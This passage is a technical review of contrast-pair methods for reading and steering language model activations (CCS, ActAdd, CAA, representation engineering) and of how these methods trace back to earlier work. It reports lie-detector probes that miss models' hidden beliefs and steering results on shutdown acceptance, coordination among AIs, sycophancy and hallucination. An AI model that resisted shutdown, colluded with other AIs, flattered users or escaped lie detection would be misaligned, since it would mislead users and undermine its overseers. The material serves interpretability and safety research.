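LAT's truthfulness vector has the same purpose as CCS and needs far fewer labels than an ordinary probe. It also has the same weakness, because principal component analysis doesn't distinguish the model's own view from a prominent opinion in the prompt. The sleeper-agent probe predicts what the model will do, not whether a given statement is true.

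A lie detector could serve the purpose of CCS indirectly. If a model answers "Yes" to a yes-no question and a reliable detector shows that it is lying, the model believes the answer is "No". Honesty instructions would be especially useful for training such a detector, because an experimenter can tell a model to answer honestly or dishonestly even when nobody knows the right answer. The labels would come from the instructions and would not depend on anyone's opinion about the answer. This would overcome the main objection to labels in the original argument for CCS, provided that the detector responds to a conflict between the model's answer and its belief.

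The evidence for that is weak. In its account of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of tests for lie detectors, *Beyond Liars' Bench* notes that detectors often fail to carry over from one type of lie to another, particularly when the conversation alone doesn't reveal the lie. Those are the cases where access to a model's beliefs would be most valuable. Activation-based detectors also did poorly on Cooney's models with hidden beliefs.

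*AgentDecept* shows how a detector can succeed without access to those beliefs. The researchers replayed falsified records from Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe could therefore detect only what a reader can infer from the record, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.979.

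## How does contrastive activation addition turn pairs into a steering vector?

Adding a direction for a concept to a model's activations can change what the model writes. Li and colleagues used this to steer LLaMA-7B toward truthful answers. Two methods from 2023 make these directions, called steering vectors, from pairs of texts. Activation addition (ActAdd) uses a single pair, while contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of labelled pairs.

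### One pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, start with two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and record the activations at a chosen layer. They subtract the second set of activations from the first. When a user's prompt later reaches the same layer, they add a multiple of this difference and let the model continue:

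new activation = h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the activation on the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the activations on "Love" and "Hate", and c sets the strength. The subtraction and the addition happen separately at each token position, starting from the first. A pair of one-word prompts therefore changes the activations at only the first few tokens of the user's prompt, which influence the rest of the text through the later layers.

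Turner and colleagues tried this on GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. Given "I hate you because", the model normally continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Subtracting "Hate" serves a similar purpose to using pairs in CCS. The activation on "Love" reflects many things besides love, such as being a short English text, and "Hate" shares most of them. In one reported example, subtracting blank space from "Love" failed, and the model still completed "I hate you because" with insults. Subtracting blank space can be enough to steer toward a topic, however. With "weddings" minus blank space at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations of one prompt mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

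The added vector can be much longer than the activation it changes. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked at c = 10, where it was nearly ten times as long. Turner and colleagues tested whether adding the vector simply inserts the word "Anger" into the prompt. They took the difference between the two words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This difference had little or no effect on how angry the text was, so most of the steering vector's effect must depend on what the earlier layers compute from the words.

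The two prompts also do not have to be examples of wanted and unwanted text. In *Activation Addition*, the original version of the paper by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, the pair "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings" steered the model toward weddings, although both prompts mention them. The effect of a single pair is therefore hard to predict from its wording alone.

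Much of the evidence for ActAdd consists of selected examples. Turner and colleagues tried different pairs until they found ones that worked, and they show the best of three continuations for each. On a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters, three of their vectors did not work as they had on GPT-2-XL. In one of their larger tests, Llama 3 continued negative film reviews. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector raised the share of positive continuations from 42% to 67% but made the text less fluent.

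The original version says that ActAdd needs no labelled data. Nobody has to label a dataset, but the user decides which prompt to subtract from which, and reversing the order reverses the vector. The later version accordingly describes the prompt pair as a minimal amount of labelled data.

### Hundreds of questions with a labelled letter

A single difference vector contains the property the user wants plus any other differences between the two prompts. Averaging over many pairs keeps what the difference vectors have in common and shrinks the rest. If the rest is independent from pair to pair, averaging 400 pairs reduces its typical size to a twentieth of its size in a single pair.

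Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made this their main change in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They found ActAdd inconsistent across behaviours and prompts. Turner is a co-author. The conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), lists the first author under her earlier name, so other papers often credit CAA to Rimsky.

CAA builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions with two options. One of the questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change, is whether the model agrees to let people make it talk less formally and use more slang. Option A is to accept the change, and option B is to refuse it.

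Both texts in the pair contain the question and both options, but one ends with the letter A and the other with B. A label records which letter matches the behaviour, here A, and the text ending in that letter is the positive member. The two texts therefore differ in a single token, as in the simplest CCS pairs, but in CAA the experimenter knows which text is positive.

Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from a set that people at Anthropic had written to evaluate language models. For hallucination and refusal, they had GPT-4 write new ones. The number of pairs ranged from 290 for corrigibility to 1,000 for hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

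For each question, they run the model on both texts and record the activation at the answer letter. With n questions, the steering vector for a given layer is

v = (1/n) · Σ [a(question i, positive letter) − a(question i, negative letter)]

A letter can be enough to express a behaviour because the model has read both options by the time it reaches the letter, so it can represent what choosing that letter means. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting the model continue writing after the letter. The model typically justified the answer it had supposedly given, even when it would not normally have agreed with that answer.

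The vectors for different behaviours have different lengths, so the researchers rescale them to make a multiplier of 1 equally strong for every behaviour. To choose a layer, they build a vector at each one, add it with multipliers of 1 and −1, and measure how much the answers to 50 held-out questions change. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers used the same questions to choose the layer and to report the results, so the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model at layer 13 may be slightly too favourable.

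When the model answers a user, CAA adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt:

new activation = old activation + m · v

A positive multiplier m strengthens the behaviour, and a negative one weakens it. Unlike ActAdd, CAA leaves the activations on the user's prompt unchanged and adds the vector at every token the model generates.

### What labels change

The averaging formula would not work on CCS pairs without labels. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the text ends with "Yes" and −1 if it ends with "No". The second is 0.5 if the text is true and −0.5 if it is false. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives (2, 1) when "Yes" is true and (2, −1) when it is false. The table applies both methods to four questions, two of which have the answer "Yes".

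| Right answer | "Yes" minus "No" | After CCS normalisation | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Yes | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| No | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| No | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| Average | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The plain average of the differences is (2, 0), which captures only the answer word, so it would be useless for steering toward truth. CCS removes this average difference by subtracting each group's average.

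The normalised differences, (0, 1) and (0, −1), lie along the truth axis, and principal component analysis would find that axis. But they don't show which end means "true". Their average is zero, so averaging them doesn't give a direction either.

With labels, we can subtract the false text's activations from the true text's in every pair. This reverses the difference vector whenever "No" is right, turning (2, −1) into (−2, 1). The first coordinate, for the answer word, is then positive for half the questions and negative for the other half, so it averages to zero, while the truth coordinate is always positive. The average, (0, 1), is the truth axis with the correct sign, obtained without normalisation.

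The answer word cancels only if "Yes" and "No" are right equally often. If "Yes" is right for a share q of the questions, the labelled average is

q · (2, 1) + (1 − q) · (−2, 1) = (4q − 2, 1)

If three in four answers are "Yes", the vector is (1, 1). Adding it would push the model's activations as far toward the word "Yes" as toward truth.

Imbalance tilts the direction of the labelled average. In CCS, the normalised differences still lie along the truth axis, but imbalance shifts the dividing line between yes and no. Researchers who tried to replicate CCS had noticed this problem.

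The tilt is easy to correct when labels are available. An experimenter can average the "Yes" questions and the "No" questions separately, then weight the two averages equally. In the example this gives ½ · [(2, 1) + (−2, 1)] = (0, 1). In CAA the letters A and B replace "Yes" and "No", so an experimenter could also include every question twice, once with each order of the options.

Labels also protect the average from prominent features that are unrelated to which answer is correct. In Farquhar and colleagues' "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, the feature that misled the unlabelled methods was the combination of the added word with the answer. Suppose this feature adds 10 to the true-minus-false difference for half the reviews and subtracts 10 for the other half, regardless of sentiment. Principal component analysis would pick it out because it varies so much. However large the feature is, it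 cancels out in the labelled average, except for a remainder due to chance.

Averaging preserves only the features that correlate with the label, but these can include unintended ones. If the corrigible answers in a dataset were usually more polite, the differences in politeness would not cancel out, and the vector would contain politeness as well. Averaging more pairs from the same dataset would not remove it.

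People can label answers for a behaviour like corrigibility fairly easily because they define the behaviour themselves. CCS, however, was meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. True-minus-false differences cannot be computed for those questions, because that requires knowing which text is true.

### Why the partners don't matter in an average

The CAA formula averages differences between partners, but one can get the same vector without knowing which texts are partners. Write pᵢ for the activation on the positive text of question i and nᵢ for the activation on the negative text. For k questions,

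(1/k) · Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ) = (1/k) · Σ pᵢ − (1/k) · Σ nᵢ

The right-hand side is a difference of means, the average positive activation minus the average negative activation. Reordering the negative texts gives each positive text a new partner but doesn't change either average, so every one-to-one matching produces the same steering vector.

The next table shows this with two questions about cake and two about being shut down. The first entry of each activation represents the topic and the second represents the behaviour. In the last column, each positive text is paired with a text on the other topic.

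| Topic | Positive text | Negative text | Difference, original partners | Difference, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | (5, 1) | (5, −1) | (0, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Cake | (5, 1) | (5, −1) | (0, 2) | (10, 2) |
| Shutdown | (−5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 2) | (−10, 2) |
| Shutdown | (−5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 2) | (−10, 2) |
| Average | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The individual differences change a lot, but their average remains (0, 2). *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering vectors to a network that simulates particle collisions, notes that when taking the difference of means, single pairs can respond strongly and their responses can still cancel in the average.

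The result of principal component analysis does depend on the pairing. Suppose we reverse the sign of every other difference, as representation reading does for honesty. The resulting vectors vary only along the behaviour entry if we keep the original pairs. The new pairs give them a variance of 100 along the topic entry and 4 along the behaviour entry, so the top principal component points along the topic.

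Later steering papers reflect this distinction. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) requires pairs for principal component analysis and gives each difference a random sign. It states that the difference of means, however, does not "require pairs of prompts". *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, but writes the steering vector as one group average minus another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives this formula as an alternative definition.

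Some researchers have no matched texts to begin with. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to subtract the average over the whole dataset from the average over the examples that show the behaviour. If a share s of the examples shows it, the overall average is s · μ₊ + (1 − s) · μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages with and without the behaviour. The result is

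μ₊ − [s · μ₊ + (1 − s) · μ₋] = (1 − s) · (μ₊ − μ₋)

This vector has the same direction as the ordinary difference of means and is only shorter, which a larger multiplier can correct.

Pairs still help CAA by balancing the content of the two groups. Every question appears once among the positive texts and once among the negative ones, so anything that depends on the question alone cancels exactly in the difference of means. If all the positive texts in the table were about cake and all the negative ones about shutdown, the difference would be (10, 2), which mostly reflects topic.

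Choosing separate questions at random for each group would avoid such a large bias, but the groups' topics would still differ somewhat by chance. With topic values of 5 and −5 and 50 questions in each group, this would typically add a difference of about 5 · √(2/50) = 1, half as large as the difference due to the behaviour. With 1,000 questions in each group it would be about 0.2, so pairing matters most when there are few examples.

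The choice of partners matters again in methods that keep the individual differences. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) subtracts from each positive activation the most similar negative one to try to isolate the relevant difference, and uses the resulting vectors separately in later steps. Several positive activations can share the same negative partner, so even the average difference may differ from the one that one-to-one matching gives.

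### Average or principal component?

CAA and representation reading both work on differences between paired texts, but they can extract different directions. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares them in an idealised case where every positive activation equals the negative one plus a constant vector. CAA's average of the differences recovers that vector exactly. The principal component analysis used in representation reading returns the direction along which the differences vary most, which may differ from that vector.

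The "Yes" and "No" example shows how much the two can differ. The table gives both results for the balanced questions. Principal component analysis centres the data first, as usual.

| Difference vectors | Average | Top principal component |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" minus "No": (2, 1) and (2, −1) | Answer word | Truth, without a sign |
| True minus false: (2, 1) and (−2, 1) | Truth, with the right sign | Answer word |

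Principal component analysis finds how the differences vary, so it can find truth in unlabelled CCS pairs, where truth varies from pair to pair. In this example, labelling the pairs makes truth constant and leaves the answer word to vary. The average then gives the truth direction, because it keeps what the differences share, but principal component analysis finds the answer word instead.

Panickssery and colleagues mention earlier work on sentiment in which averaging and principal component analysis gave similar vectors. Even when the two methods agree, principal component analysis doesn't determine the vector's sign. *EasySteer* (2025), a software package for steering, uses labels to set the sign, reversing the vector if the positive examples don't score higher on average than the negative ones.

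### Letters and behaviours

Before computing a steering vector, Panickssery and colleagues use principal component analysis to check whether a dataset is suitable. They plot the activations at the answer letters along the top two components and look for groups. They call grouping by whether the text ends in A or B "letter clustering", and grouping by whether the chosen answer shows the behaviour "behavioral clustering".

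The two kinds of clustering closely match the two differences that Burns and colleagues identified between the texts in a CCS pair: the answer word and the truth value.

| | CCS | CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted difference | "Yes" or "No" | A or B |
| Wanted difference | True or false | Shows the behaviour or its opposite |
| How the unwanted difference is removed | Subtracting the average for each answer word | Cancelling in the labelled average |
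| What sets the sign | Nothing in the loss | The label |

In both methods, the unwanted difference is always present because the pairs are built from it, but the wanted difference appears only if the model works out what the answer means in context. Panickssery and colleagues found that the answer letters could always be told apart, while activations began to group by behaviour about a third of the way through the layers, often suddenly. For refusal in the smaller Llama 2 model, the groups were visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

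A plausible reason for the delay is that a letter alone doesn't indicate a behaviour. The model has to combine it with the option beside it, which may be the corrigible answer in one question and the opposite in the next. Similarly, the model has to combine the answer in a CCS pair with the question to determine whether it is true, since "Yes" is true for some questions and false for others.

At layers where activations group only by answer letter, a balanced CAA dataset should give a vector that contains little except noise, because the letter differences cancel and the activations do not yet group by behaviour. This could explain why CAA has little effect when the vector comes from a very early layer, though adding a good vector at the wrong layer could have the same result.

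Contrastive activation addition also relies more on the experimenter's judgement than contrast-consistent search does, because whether an answer counts as sycophantic depends on how someone wrote and labelled the question, while whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the experimenter. For hallucination, the labels come close to tracking truth, because the positive answer is the false one. In one question, the positive answer is that the Marauder's Map, a magical object from the Harry Potter books, played a role in the United States entering the First World War. A dataset like this could yield a truth direction with its sign reversed, but it could also yield a direction for going along with absurd suggestions.

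### Results on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the chat versions of Llama 2, with 50 held-out questions for each. The scores below are the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour, with the vector subtracted (−1), absent (0) or added (+1) at layer 13.

| Behaviour | 13B, −1 | 13B, 0 | 13B, +1 | 7B, −1 | 7B, 0 | 7B, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
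| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

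"Myopic reward" means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because a high score means the model is comfortable with being shut down. The instructions for rating its longer answers give 10 points for this, and adding the vector made the model reply "Please feel free to unplug me". In CAA the label alone determines which way a vector points, whatever the behaviour is called.

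Subtracting the vector lowered the score for every behaviour in both models. Adding it usually raised the score, often by a lot. In the larger model, corrigibility went from 0.57 to 0.83. The paper says CAA steered all the behaviours consistently, but adding the vector lowered sycophancy from 0.63 to 0.60 in the larger model and from 0.69 to 0.62 in the smaller one. It also lowered myopic reward very slightly in the smaller model.

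A drop of 0.03 on 50 questions could be chance. The researchers also finetuned the smaller model on the positive answers, meaning that they continued its training on them. It then chose the positive answer for at least 84% of the test questions on the other six behaviours, but for only 44% on sycophancy. Averaging and finetuning are very different ways of learning from the same answers, and neither carried over to the sycophancy test questions, which suggests that the problem lies in the data and not in the averaging.

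Another weakness of the multiple-choice test is that it uses the same format as the pairs. If A were the positive answer more often than B in both the pairs and the test, a vector that partly encoded the letter A would raise the score without affecting the behaviour. Open-ended questions rule this out because their answers contain no letter choices. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's written answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed each behaviour.

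| Behaviour | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

The vectors for corrigibility and myopic reward clearly affected free text, so they can't consist only of a preference for an answer letter. Sycophancy now moved in the intended direction, although the scores remained very low. Refusal hardly changed at a multiplier of 1, despite a large effect on the multiple-choice questions. Coordination with other AIs rose even when the researchers subtracted the vector. Larger multipliers had stronger effects but eventually made the text worse, so the researchers limited the range.

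A simpler way to change a chat model's behaviour is to ask for it in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On the multiple-choice questions with the larger model, adding the vector raised the score more than prompting did for four of the seven behaviours. Prompting did better for myopic reward, sycophancy and refusal. The two often worked best together. For corrigibility, the score was 0.79 with the prompt alone, 0.83 with the vector alone, and 0.93 with both.

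Finetuning on the positive answers had a larger effect than CAA on open-ended answers for five of the seven behaviours. For example, it raised corrigibility to 6.49, compared with 4.70 for CAA. But finetuning reduced sycophancy to zero, while CAA increased it, and finetuning had a smaller effect than CAA on myopic reward. CAA took about five minutes on one graphics processor, compared with ten minutes on two for finetuning. Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the finetuning settings or search exhaustively for good prompts, so the comparisons with finetuning and prompting may both favour CAA.

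Researchers can also use the vectors to read activations. Panickssery and colleagues compared the refusal vector with the smaller model's activations on its own answer to a request for help with hacking. Activations on phrases such as "I cannot help" aligned with the vector, while those on words describing the hacking pointed in the opposite direction. A vector from Llama 2 before Meta trained it for chat also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. Chat training therefore doesn't seem to have created the direction.

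Steering had modest side effects on a test of general knowledge, in which the larger model chose between a right and a wrong answer. Its average probability for the right answer was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with the different vectors. Subtracting the hallucination vector gave the lowest figure, though one would expect it to help if that vector were simply the opposite of a truth vector. Subtracting the sycophancy vector also lowered the average, to 0.58, but raised the score on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, from 0.60 to 0.62.

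## Where did the steering methods get their contrast pairs?

Some CCS pairs have almost the same form as CAA pairs. For news articles, Burns and colleagues ended the two texts with "choice 1" and "choice 2", much as CAA ends its texts with A and B. CCS came out about a year before CAA, so the steering methods might seem to have borrowed their pairs from it.

Each later method's use of contrast pairs has three possible origins. The paper introducing the method may state that it builds on CCS (documented descent). The method and CCS may both draw on the same older work (shared ancestry). Or the method's developers may have reached a similar idea separately (independent arrival).

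### Word vectors and smile vectors

Researchers were subtracting paired vectors nearly ten years before CCS. A word embedding assigns each word a single vector, which a program learns from the words that tend to appear near it. Unlike an activation, this vector stays the same whatever text the word appears in. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies:

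king − man + woman ≈ queen

Suppose the first number in each vector stands for royalty and the second for gender. If "man" is (0, 1), "woman" is (0, −1) and "king" is (3, 1), then "king" − "man" + "woman" is (3, −1), which is royal and female. The same arithmetic gives Japan as the answer to "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?" The difference between the vectors of two words that contrast in one respect can thus serve as a direction, and adding it to a third word's vector changes that word in the same respect.

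Similar arithmetic works in image generators, which turn a vector of numbers into a picture. In 2016, both Larsen and colleagues and White changed this vector to make a face smile. A common way to find the change to make, called an attribute vector, is to subtract the average vector for faces that don't smile from the average for faces that do. This is a difference of means, the same calculation that CAA performs on a language model's activations. Zou and colleagues list six studies from 2015 to 2021 that edited generated images through internal representations of concepts.

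### Ten pairs of gendered words

The closest forerunner of CCS's pairs is in Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues' study of gender stereotypes in word embeddings, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They chose ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair. They then applied principal component analysis to the ten difference vectors.

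The top component explained far more of the variance than any other. The variance was spread much more evenly when ten random vectors replaced the differences, with results averaged over 1,000 draws. Projecting other words onto the difference between "she" and "he" also sorted them by gender.

Emmons discussed the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in the post where he argued that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's accuracy. He thought their method looked very much like principal component analysis on contrast pairs. In both cases, researchers build pairs that differ in one respect, subtract, take the top component and score new items along it. But he worried that Bolukbasi and colleagues had picked favourable examples. They used only ten difference vectors, and they plotted only some of the words without explaining how they chose them. He took the study as a source of intuition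 about how the method works rather than as firm evidence that it works.

The two procedures treat the average difference in opposite ways. Bolukbasi and colleagues centred each pair on its own midpoint, which keeps any difference that all the pairs share. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for gender and the second for everything else, and that "she" is (2, 5), "he" is (−2, 5), "daughter" is (2, −5) and "son" is (−2, −5). The four vectors vary most in the second number. Subtracting each pair's midpoint, (0, 5) or (0, −5), leaves only (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the top component is gender.

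CCS uses normalisation to remove the difference its pairs share, because that difference mostly reflects the answer word. The gender study is closer in this respect to representation reading, which keeps the average difference within its honesty pairs.

### Where the CCS paper cites the gender study

Burns and colleagues had noted the resemblance before Emmons did. Their paper cites Bolukbasi and colleagues only once, in an appendix, where they describe the variant that uses the top principal component. They call this variant "similar in spirit" to the earlier work but point out that their own method needs no labels.

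That difference lies in how the pairs are made. A person who picks "she" and "he" knows which word is female, but a script can append "Yes" and "No" to a question without any information about which text is true. The principal component analysis doesn't use this knowledge in either study, so swapping "she" and "he" in one of the ten pairs would leave the gender direction unchanged.

The citation shows that Burns and colleagues knew the gender study when they finished their paper, but not that they got the idea of pairs from it. They similarly compare their other variant, the bimodal search, to linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936. They plausibly based the variant with principal components on Bolukbasi and colleagues' work, but their paper documents only a similarity.

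Burns and colleagues derive the contrast pairs for CCS from the logic of negation. They acknowledge two 2022 papers, by Jung and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, that also used consistency without labels, but those methods worked with a model's outputs rather than its activations.

### Activation addition and the maze network

The next table shows what three later papers cite, and for what purpose.

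| Paper | Word-vector arithmetic (2013) | Gender pairs (2016) | CCS (2022) | ActAdd (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | As a forerunner | Not cited | As evidence that directions represent concepts | – |
| Representation engineering | As structure in embeddings | As a finding about bias | For representations of truth, and as a rival method | For difference vectors |
| CAA | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | As the method it extends |

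Turner and colleagues trace activation addition to their earlier work on a small neural network trained to find cheese in a maze. In a series of forum posts in early 2023, some of them compared the network's activations on the same maze with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference while the network ran made it behave much as if the cheese were absent. Adding a "top-right vector", described in another post, sent the network toward that corner of the maze.

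The two versions of a maze are a contrast pair made of images, and replacing the images with texts such as "Love" and "Hate" is a small change. The maze work is the best documented origin of the pairs in ActAdd. But the maze posts appeared a few months after CCS, so the dates alone don't rule out that CCS influenced them.

Turner and colleagues credit other researchers with pioneering the wider practice of changing a language model's activations. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) found vectors that made an unmodified model produce a chosen sentence almost perfectly, but each vector needed its own search by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment also used in training. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) learned vectors that edited what a model treated as fact. Earlier, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) used a separate classifier to help adjust activations.

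None of these methods obtained its vectors by subtracting activations on two prompts. Turner and colleagues include a table that sorts steering methods by the source of their vectors, and they list differences between prompt pairs as their own contribution. CCS isn't in the table, but the table covers only methods that change a model's behaviour, which CCS was not designed to do.

They do cite CCS elsewhere, as one of five papers given as evidence that directions in activation space represent high-level properties. They also call a pair of prompts a "contrast pair" without giving a source for the term, which Burns and colleagues had already used. The term may come from CCS, but it is also an obvious name for two contrasting prompts.

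CCS needs a statement and its negation, exactly one of which is true. Turner and colleagues reason differently about their pairs, comparing them to preference statements in formal logic, which express that one thing is preferable to another. "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings" can both be false, and neither has to be the right answer to a question.

ActAdd and CCS are best described as sharing a source, the arithmetic of word vectors. ActAdd cites that arithmetic directly, and CCS is connected to it through the study of gendered words, which used the same kind of subtraction. Nothing in the ActAdd paper suggests that ActAdd adapted the CCS procedure.

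### Inference-time intervention

Turner and colleagues write that Li and colleagues "independently developed a similar method" in inference-time intervention. The dates are consistent with this. The forum post that introduced activation addition for language models appeared in May 2023, Li and colleagues' paper in June, and the ActAdd paper in August. But Turner and colleagues are describing another group's work, so their statement is limited evidence of independence.

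Li and colleagues knew about CCS, because a CCS direction was one of the four they tested for steering. But they used it as a comparison for their own direction. The direction that worked best was the difference of means, which needs labels but not pairs, so their method did not inherit CCS's pairs.

### Representation engineering

Zou and colleagues had more contact with CCS than the other steering researchers did, and their debt to it is the hardest to judge. They cite Burns and colleagues for finding representations of truthfulness, and say this work showed that models often know the right answer even when they repeat a misconception. That claim is stronger than the original experiments support, because the misleading prompts substantially reduced the accuracy of only one model's answers.

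Zou and colleagues document that their use of difference vectors descends from earlier work. They cite ActAdd, which they describe as the culmination of the series of posts that began with the maze network, and say that they build on this line of work. In an appendix, they also subtract a model's activation on "Hate" from its activation on "Love" as a simple baseline for reading how pleasant a situation is. Turner and colleagues had used the same pair as a central example for ActAdd.

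The main reading method of Zou and colleagues also applies principal component analysis to the differences, which ActAdd does not do. They say this step gave a better direction in their experiments, and they cite nobody for it. Burns and colleagues had already described almost the same step, in their paper's introduction and in a separate section. Zou and colleagues copied CCS's accuracies on DeBERTa from that paper into a table of their own but left out the variant that uses principal components, which is the most similar to their method. They also cite the study of gendered words, but for its finding about bias rather than its calculation.

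Personal connections make it more likely that the idea came from CCS. Seven people wrote a widely used test of general knowledge published in 2021. Two of them, Burns and Steinhardt, later co-wrote the CCS paper, and the other five, including Zou and Hendrycks, later co-wrote *Representation Engineering*. Emmons, who recommended starting with principal component analysis on contrast pairs in a May 2023 post, published a benchmark that same year with five people who also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*. That paper doesn't cite his post.

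Two other connections are weaker. Alex Mallen, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, also led the study of "quirky" models, which tested CCS and principal component analysis on the same pairs. That study appeared later, so it doesn't show that he introduced the method to *Representation Engineering*. The CCS paper also thanks an "Alex Pan" for comments. This may be Alexander Pan of Berkeley, one of Zou's co-authors.

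At least some of the paper's authors had probably seen the CCS variant before they settled on their own method, but principal component analysis is a standard tool that anyone with a set of difference vectors might try. The paper documents that its aim of reading truth from activations without labels came from CCS, but not that its calculation did.

The honesty pairs have yet another stated source, neuroscience. Zou and colleagues compare their method to brain imaging and borrow many neuroscience terms. To find a function such as honesty, they design an "experimental task" that requires the function and a "reference task" that does not, then compare the model's activity on the two. Experimenters in many fields compare a condition with a control this way, so these pairs need not have come from CCS.

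### Contrastive activation addition

The clearest of these links is CAA's descent from ActAdd. Panickssery and colleagues begin their account of earlier work with ActAdd and present CAA as a fix for ActAdd's weaknesses. Turner co-wrote both papers.

They then discuss three other methods. Inference-time intervention, they write, obtains its vectors with the same difference of means but applies them to selected attention heads. They say their work builds on that of Zou and colleagues by concentrating on steering instead of reading. The last method, by Liu, Xing and James Zou (2023), changes the attention activations at every layer to reduce toxicity or alter style. James Zou was also an author of the 2016 study of gendered words, so he worked on both gender directions and the steering of language models.

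The paper doesn't mention CCS in this discussion or cite it among its 28 references. Burns is listed there only because he co-wrote the 2021 general-knowledge test that Panickssery and colleagues used to check whether steering harmed the model.

The omission is striking because Panickssery and colleagues count their close pairing as an advantage. They say that, compared with Zou and colleagues' method, their multiple-choice format gives pairs that differ "by only a single token". Many of the pairs in CCS already did, or came close. The letter clustering they check for also has a counterpart in CCS, the difference between the answer words. They don't mention the precedent in either place.

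The format of the source questions explains CAA's contrast pairs more simply. Most of the questions came from the Anthropic evaluation set, which Perez and colleagues published in 2022, and already had two lettered options. Appending each letter in turn was enough to produce two nearly identical texts. Evan Hubinger co-authored both the evaluation set and the CAA paper.

CAA most likely took the subtraction from ActAdd and the form of its pairs from the evaluation questions. If so, it was developed independently of CCS, despite their similarity. CCS could still have influenced CAA indirectly, because Panickssery and colleagues knew the work of Zou and colleagues, who had compared their method with CCS.

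### Who gets the credit in surveys?

Histories of steering usually start with methods that change a model's activations, so CCS has little place in them. One introductory survey for AI alignment researchers credits Turner and colleagues as the first to extract vectors for concepts from a language model's activations and use them to steer its behaviour. It describes Zou and colleagues' work as an influential sequel, and CAA as a later refinement. The survey says that many methods use pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, but it treats this as part of the general recipe and doesn't say who introduced it.

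The survey acknowledges that a few researchers had already located concepts and tried to manipulate them, mostly to check findings about how models work, and that others had found vectors that produce a particular sentence. Turner and colleagues give more credit to Subramani and colleagues and to Hernandez and colleagues, whom they call the pioneers of activation engineering. The two accounts are compatible if "first" means the first to compute a vector for a broad concept directly from prompts, without a search. If it means the first to steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, earlier work should get the credit.

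Neither account establishes who first used contrast pairs on a language model's activations, but CCS predates the maze posts and every steering method discussed here that uses such pairs.

### What a reference list can prove

A citation proves that at least one author knew of a work by the time the paper was finished, but not that the work gave them the idea. Authors often find similar research after completing their own, and reviewers ask them to add citations. The wording around a citation is better evidence, because "building on" describes where an idea came from and "similar in spirit" doesn't.

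A missing citation proves even less. The CAA paper cites neither CCS nor work on word-vector arithmetic, but Turner co-wrote both it and the ActAdd paper, which cites both lines of work. At least one CAA author therefore very probably knew of CCS. The authors may have left out these citations only because they saw their method as part of steering research and chose the related work accordingly.
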